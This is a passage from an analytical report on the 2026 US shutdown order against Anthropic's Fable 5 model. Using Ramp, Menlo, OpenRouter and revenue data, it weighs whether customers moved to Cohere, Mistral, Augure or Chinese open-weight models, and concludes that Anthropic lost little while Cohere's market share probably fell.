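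The official who spoke to Axios said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. That would apply to both Google and OpenAI. On July 2, after the order had ended, Fortune (2026) reported that the US still had "essentially a licensing regime" for the most advanced models. A second American supplier is still useful if Anthropic has an outage, raises its prices or quarrels with the White House again, but it does little for a foreign buyer worried about US government restrictions.

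### Mistral

Mistral is the company most like Cohere. It sells mainly to large organisations, publishes open-weight models and helps customers run them on their own infrastructure. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had been warning about American control of AI since at least 2025.

At Mistral, Mensch sounded much calmer about the shutdown than Joelle Pineau did at Cohere. In an interview for *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026), he called it "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about". Asked about the week after the order, he said it had been "more hectic for our customers than for us". A company overwhelmed with calls from new buyers would probably not describe the week that way, though he may have been playing down the excitement. The remark also suggests that some of Mistral's customers were using Claude.

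Mistral's customer numbers rose over the summer, though it is hard to tell by how much. Time (2026) reported at the end of April that the company had more than 100 major business clients. *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral's September funding announcement, put the figure at more than 125. If the April number was close to 100, Mistral added about 25 large customers in a little over four months, and at an even pace about 17 of those came after June 12. But "more than 100" could also have meant 120, in which case the number hardly increased.

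Even if Mistral gained 17 new customers, they would not all have come because of the shutdown. Its chief revenue officer, Marjorie Janiewicz, told Nolan that most customers were on "very large strategic" deals lasting several years. Such deals take a long time to negotiate, so talks on some of those signed by September had probably begun before June. The September announcement named three customers, and two of them, ASML and HSBC, were already on Time's list in April.

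Mistral's revenue is also hard to interpret. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* estimated the company's ARR at $400 million in January, up from about $20 million a year earlier. In May, a month before the order, Mensch told French lawmakers that Mistral was aiming for €1 billion (about $1.1 billion) by the end of 2026, French Tech Journal reported. Because Mistral set that target before the shutdown, meeting it would not by itself show that the shutdown had an effect. A result well above €1 billion would be better evidence.

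Two figures could indicate new demand from outside Europe, but they probably measure different things, such as signed orders and recognised revenue. Mensch said in May that about 75% of sales were in Europe, while Nolan reported in August that around 40% of revenue came from the US and other non-European clients. If the figures are comparable, the non-European share rose from about 25% to 40% in about three months. Unless European sales fell, total revenue would have had to grow by at least a quarter in that time, with most of the growth outside Europe.

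Mistral raised €3 billion in September, in a round led by Samsung Electronics that valued it at more than €21 billion. In the week after the order, The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* had reported that Mistral was discussing a round of that size at a valuation of about €20 billion. So Mistral's valuation, like Cohere's, barely changed after June. Mistral did not mention the shutdown when it announced the round, though it said demand for control and independence was "growing internationally".

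The French state is Mistral's best-documented government customer, but the relationship predates June. The armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral in January. According to The Next Web, by the week after the order France had also pledged to give every civil servant an assistant powered by Mistral, and Mistral had signed a five-year deal to supply AI for the country's nuclear operations. Both were very likely under discussion before the order, since five days is too short to arrange and announce either one.

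French politicians pushed harder for Mistral after the shutdown. Jordan Bardella, president of the National Rally party, wanted France to speed up its support for the company, and others called on Europe to build its own models faster. This could lead to contracts in 2027, but the politicians calling for sovereign AI may not be the ones who choose a ministry's software.

Buyers who chose Mistral also had to accept a weaker model. "Today, we do not yet own the best language models," Mensch wrote that week. Mistral sells to European governments, but a study by Estonian researchers ranked its top model around 47th of 60 at filtering Russian disinformation. Mistral launched a stronger open-weight model, Large 4, on October 6, according to *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026). Fable 5 had returned three months earlier.

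A buyer outside France who uses Mistral's online service faces legal risk from the French government and the EU instead of the US government. Some American risk remains, since Mistral's computing capacity runs on Nvidia chips and the company recently expanded its partnership with Microsoft. Customers who run Mistral's models on their own machines have the same protection as those who run Cohere's models on theirs.

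### Augure

Augure, a small Toronto company, told BetaKit in June about a large increase in inquiries, but it gave no number either. For a small company, 30 extra emails in a week could be a large increase, so the statement is weak evidence of the size of the market.

Augure competes with ChatGPT and Claude for Canadian professionals who have strict duties of confidentiality, privacy or national security. Augure says it hosts all its data in Montreal, outside the reach of the US CLOUD Act, which can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. That protects against a different problem from the one in June, when customers lost access to a model but their data stayed where it was. Whether Augure could keep running after a US order depends on whose models it uses.

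Buyers can adopt an online platform faster than a private deployment, so Augure may have been able to turn its June inquiries into sales sooner than Cohere could. Augure's accounts would probably have been small.

### Open-weight models

The best measure of actual use comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach models from many companies. Its data count the work customers sent to the models, which makes them stronger evidence than a company's description of its phone calls. Gordon reported that in the week of the order, OpenRouter's four most-used models all came from Chinese companies (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi).

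The Chinese lead on OpenRouter that week was not a result of the shutdown, because Anthropic received the order on a Friday evening and at most two days of the week came after it. An effect would show only if Chinese models gained share faster in the following weeks than they had in the spring. Politis reported around the end of June that use of Chinese systems had surged, but attributed this to cost.

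DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, about a fourteenth of Fable 5's $50. V4 performed at roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), came within a percentage point of Opus 4.8 on one test of agents, at about a fifth of the cost.

Zhipu's shares rose more than 30% on the Monday after the order. The company had just released GLM-5.2, so investors may have been reacting to the new model, the shutdown or both. Zhipu tried to benefit from the shutdown, saying that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

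The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) described open-weight coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Zhipu as an "instant second source" for businesses. That is fair for a software team that can download a model and try it the same day, but a bank would need weeks or months before it could rely on one.

Buyers could also combine several cheaper models using a harness, the software that gives models tools and decides which model does which job. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reported that one group had matched Fable's performance this way. A company with good engineers could therefore have come closer to replacing Fable 5 than individual models' scores suggest, though it would have had to build and maintain the harness.

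OpenRouter's figures are a poor measure of how many buyers were protecting themselves against another shutdown. Developers who use DeepSeek through a marketplace still depend on another company's servers, although they can look for another host for the same model. A bank that has downloaded the model is much better protected, but the marketplace does not record the bank's use.

Some organisations, especially defence ministries, would be reluctant to use a Chinese model even on an isolated network. They could choose open-weight models from Cohere or Mistral instead. More open-weight models may also become available, since more than 50 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Cohere, signed an open letter from Nvidia's chief executive in July supporting their release, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (McLauchlan, 2026). Anthropic did not sign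 the letter.

### Why add a supplier without leaving Anthropic?

Nolan reported in August that the shutdown had accelerated a move towards systems that let companies swap one model for another. In a typical system, a company's applications send requests to software that holds a list of approved models. The software sends difficult work to an expensive model and routine work to a cheap one. If a model becomes unavailable, the software sends the request to the next one on the list. Staff have to test their instructions on every model.

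A company with such a system has little reason to leave Anthropic. It can keep using Claude where Claude is best and give the second supplier enough work to confirm that the backup works. The arrangement may also save money, which would make it easier to justify to a finance department than if it were only insurance against a rare event.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on 20 billion output tokens from Fable 5. After the shutdown, it moves a tenth of this work to DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Ignoring input costs, and assuming both models need the same number of tokens, Anthropic loses $100,000 a year and DeepSeek gains about $7,000. The company now has a second supplier but gives it less than 1% of its spending.

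This company would answer yes to a survey asking whether it had added a supplier since June, but no to one asking whether it had left Anthropic. A survey would be much more informative if it asked what share of their work or spending companies gave each supplier before and after the shutdown. It would also need to ask why they changed, since a company that moved work to save money might have done so without the shutdown.

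Governments were also looking for ways to keep American suppliers. On June 3, the European Commission proposed rules that would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10% of cloud contracts and leave the rest open to all suppliers, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). After the order, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, urged EU countries to explore bringing Anthropic to Europe. He offered the company "legal certainty, market access, capital", but did not say whether the move would mean a European subsidiary, storing data in Europe or a looser arrangement.

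## Did Anthropic lose customers, and did Cohere gain market share?

Anthropic kept adding business customers in the United States during and after the June shutdown, and its revenue rose steeply over the summer. Cohere also grew, but business spending on AI grew much faster, so Cohere's share of that spending probably fell. The main measurements of market share don't appear to list Cohere separately. There is very little data on customers outside the US, who had the most reason to leave Anthropic.

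### How many American businesses paid Anthropic?

The best monthly record comes from Ramp, an American corporate card and bill payment company. Its Ramp AI Index uses payments by more than 70,000 US businesses, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026). Ramp counts a business as an Anthropic customer in any month when the business pays for a Claude subscription or tokens.

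Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, published in May, reported that Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April, by 34.4% of businesses to 32.3%. Ramp then changed its method to capture more spending by large companies, which raised both figures. The monthly changes it reported for May imply that OpenAI would still have been ahead in April under the new method, by 39.6% to 38.5%. Only the figures from May onwards are comparable with each other.

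| Month (2026) | Anthropic | Change in points | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% | 1.5 |
| June | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | 3.8 |
| August | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% | 4.0 |
| September | About 43.7% | About 0 | About 40.6% | About 3.1 |
| October | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% | 4.2 |

The September row is an estimate calculated from the October changes reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

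June's rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that paid Anthropic on June 2 and cancelled on June 15 still counted as a customer that month. Such cancellations could not show up until July. Anthropic's share rose again that month, by 1.1 points, so if some American businesses left because of the shutdown, more joined.

The Decoder pointed out that the index counts how many businesses pay, not how much they spend, so Anthropic could still have lost revenue without a drop in the index. A bank that moved half its Claude spending to another supplier would still count as one Anthropic customer. The largest customers matter most, since Kharazian found that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from firms on Ramp.

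### Did the dispute help Anthropic?

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, predicted in June that the dispute with the government would not hurt Anthropic's sales to businesses. "If anything, it'll probably boost them," Kharazian said in TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s latest feud with the Trump admin may actually help it* (2026).

The prediction relied on events in March, when the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its business revenue kept growing after the declaration, according to Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026), and Ramp's data showed more businesses choosing Anthropic over OpenAI for their first AI contract.

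Kharazian was right that American businesses would not abandon Anthropic, but the monthly figures don't show a boost. Anthropic gained 2.5 points in May and then an average of less than 0.8 points a month until October. Its lead over OpenAI grew from 1.5 points to 4.2, though it had already been gaining on OpenAI for a year.

The slowdown in Anthropic's growth may be unrelated to the shutdown. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that fewer businesses were starting to use AI of any kind in August. The publicity may have kept Anthropic's growth from slowing even more, but the index can't show whether it did.

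March was also an imperfect guide to June because the supply chain decision left Claude on sale to ordinary businesses, whereas the June order took a product away from them. And Ramp's customers are American, while the order targeted foreigners.

Fable 5 sold poorly to businesses after it returned. In its first month back, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 23% of spending on OpenAI's models. Businesses spent three and a half times as much on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, according to Ramp's July figures, reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026).

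Ramp attributed the weak demand for Fable 5 to its price, which was about twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers who feared another shutdown order would also have kept their work on Opus 4.8, so some of the weak demand could be a lasting effect of the shutdown. Price is the simpler explanation, because Ramp found that businesses were also limiting their use of other companies' expensive models. Either way, most of these customers kept paying Anthropic.

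### What happened to Anthropic's revenue?

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Willison cites Financial Times figures of $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, an increase of about 38% over the two months that included the shutdown.

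The May figure fits what Anthropic expected before the order. Fortune (2026) reported on June 1 that the company expected $10.9 billion in second-quarter revenue, an annual rate of about $44 billion.

Anthropic probably lost little revenue directly from the 19 days without Fable 5. At May's rate, its total revenue over that period would have been about $2.4 billion. Fable 5 later accounted for 11.4% of the model spending that Ramp tracks. If it had provided the same share of Anthropic's revenue, the sales at stake would have been about $280 million. The actual loss was probably smaller, because customers could send the same work to Opus 4.8.

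Business spending on AI jumped 42% in July but rose only 1.5% across August and September, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article. Kharazian found that spending on tokens grew by 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI in October.

Price cuts by both companies explain much of this. According to SnipVote's summary, Anthropic's securities filing estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. If customers had left because of the shutdown, the amount of work sent to Claude would more likely have fallen, but across the market businesses were buying more tokens and paying less for each.

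Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported on October 2 that Anthropic had warned, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that government actions could lead to lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that customers had left.

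The forecasting company FutureSearch had expected little effect on customers. In June it lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list its shares by May 21, 2027 from about 88% to about 78%, and attributed the cut to "disclosure rather than demand". It thought regulators would take longer to review the filing if Anthropic had to explain that the US government could shut off its best product. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

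### Where does Cohere appear in the market share figures?

Cohere has no published share of its own in any of the main 2026 sources, which measure four different things.

Ramp counts American businesses that pay a supplier directly, so it would miss a Canadian bank. It could also record a purchase of Cohere's models through Amazon's cloud as a payment to Amazon.

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates how much businesses spend on models through APIs, which let a company's software send requests to a model. The estimate may exclude licences for models that run on the customer's own servers.

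**Tokens.** OpenRouter, the model marketplace, counts the text that passes through it. Private deployments never do.

Okta, which sells login software, looks at which AI tools people at more than 20,000 organisations open. But a bank's employees could use a Cohere model inside the bank's own software without Okta recording Cohere's name.

Cohere earns most of its revenue from private deployments, so three of the four sources would largely miss that revenue. Ramp could record a payment for a private deployment, but Cohere's known customers are mainly large companies and public bodies outside the US. All four sources have a gap in government purchases, because work on an isolated government network doesn't go through a marketplace and a ministry is unlikely to pay with a Ramp card.

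Menlo estimates that Anthropic received 55% of business spending on APIs in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier, while OpenAI received 31% and Google 9%. That leaves 5%, down from 12% a year earlier, for all other suppliers combined, including Cohere, Mistral and the Chinese companies. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and has an interest in a high estimate, but Ramp's data also puts Anthropic ahead.

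A rough comparison that includes private deployments also suggests that Cohere lost share. Menlo puts all business spending on using AI at $177 billion by September 2026, 5.4 times the previous year's level. Cohere's ARR grew 165%, to about 2.7 times its earlier level. If both figures are right, Cohere's market share roughly halved, from about 0.45% to 0.22%.

Those percentages are imprecise, because Menlo's total includes many products that Cohere does not sell and the two growth figures may not cover exactly the same months. But unless Menlo overstated the market's growth by a factor of two, Cohere lost share. Cohere may still have gained share in the narrower market for private deployments, which nobody appears to measure.

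The market also grew most in coding, where Cohere is weakest. Menlo estimates that businesses spent $34 billion on coding applications, the largest category. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending on Ramp that Kharazian could assign to a department. Cohere has a better chance with customer service teams, which often need a cheap model that follows set procedures. Their share of that spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but it isn't yet clear how much of it went to Cohere.

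### Did American businesses add other suppliers?

The share of businesses using model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, including open-weight and Chinese ones, grew during the year, but not noticeably faster after the shutdown. Ramp, which tracks payments to these platforms, found that 4.5% of businesses that spent money on AI used one in January, 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August. The share rose by about 0.26 percentage points a month through June and 0.3 points a month afterwards, a difference too small to mean much.

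These businesses were mostly adding the platforms to the AI services they already had. Of the businesses using the platforms in June, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. They also spent heavily on AI, with a median of $248 per employee that month, compared with $10.59 for the typical business that paid for AI.

In Okta's data, the share of organisations using a single AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points between May and June, a small move in the same direction. Some of the drop could come from companies that added a backup in the two weeks after the order, but businesses were already adding AI tools for other reasons, and Okta's figures end in June.

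SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gained the most on Ramp in the autumn. Its share of American businesses rose by 2.2 percentage points in October alone, to 6.3%. Kharazian credited its coding product and a popular agent. SpaceXAI is also American, so the June shutdown was probably not a major concern for the businesses that chose it.

### How much business would Cohere have needed?

Cohere's estimated ARR of $398 million is about 0.6% of Anthropic's $65 billion. If customers had moved that share of their Anthropic spending to Cohere, Cohere's ARR would have doubled. Moving 0.1%, or $65 million, would have increased it by 16%.

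Losing customers to Cohere would have had little effect on Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about $18 billion between May and July, and at that pace it grew by the equivalent of Cohere's entire ARR in less than a day and a half. Price cuts reportedly reduced Anthropic's growth by $600 million, which is more than Cohere's annual revenue.

The calculation assumes that each dollar moved from Anthropic becomes a dollar of revenue for Cohere. If Cohere charged half as much for the same work, customers would still need to move only about 1.2% of their Anthropic spending to double Cohere's ARR. The two revenue figures also aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic's includes usage that can change from month to month.

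Cohere's ARR could have doubled without Anthropic losing any large customers. Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year at the start of June, according to PitchBook (2026). The doubling would have required each of them to move $400,000 a year to Cohere.

Growth from other customers would have hidden the loss. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, which means that customers were now paying $140 for every $100 they had paid a year earlier, even after subtracting those that had left. At that rate of growth, a loss of 0.6% is well within the error of the estimate.

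Ramp's index would not have shown it either. At Cohere's average of about $1.3 million per customer, doubling its ARR would take another 300 customers. If all 300 were among the 70,000 American businesses on Ramp and all stopped paying Anthropic, Anthropic's share would have fallen by 0.4 points, less than it gained in June. Most would have been outside Ramp's data or kept using Claude.

Anthropic's strong summer rules out a mass departure of American customers, which nobody at Cohere had claimed, but it doesn't rule out a large gain for Cohere. Evidence against such a gain has to come from data on Cohere itself. We can look at its contracts, revenue growth and likely market share, and none of them shows a large gain.

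### Did buyers outside the US behave differently?

Anthropic may have lost customers and Cohere may have gained market share, but the sources that would show this are missing or badly timed. Ramp covers American businesses. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries about their organisations' use of AI, but finished on June 8, four days before the order, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

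The few known cases don't show foreign companies avoiding Anthropic. On June 18, while Fable 5 was unavailable, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and announced deals with the South Korean companies NAVER, Samsung SDS, LG CNS and Nexon, according to Pokee AI's *America's First AI Software Export Ban Leaves Anthropic's Flagship Models Dark*. Anthropic also signed an agreement on AI safety and cybersecurity with South Korea's science ministry.

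Anthropic must have negotiated most of this before June 12, so the deals don't prove that the companies were unconcerned. But the companies could have postponed the announcements and didn't. LG CNS was already one of Cohere's partners in Asia. A company that wants several suppliers may add Anthropic to Cohere as easily as the other way round.

Sales by region would be a better test than a few announcements. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to publish regular accounts, which normally separate domestic from foreign revenue. If foreign sales grew more slowly than American ones from July, that would suggest the order had deterred some buyers, although differences in price or competition could have the same effect.

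Even those accounts might not show a gain for Cohere. If a quarter of Anthropic's July revenue came from abroad (an invented share), foreign customers were paying it about $16 billion a year. Moving 2.5% of that spending to Cohere would have doubled Cohere's ARR, and Anthropic's foreign sales would still have risen if the other 97.5% grew at anywhere near the company's usual pace.
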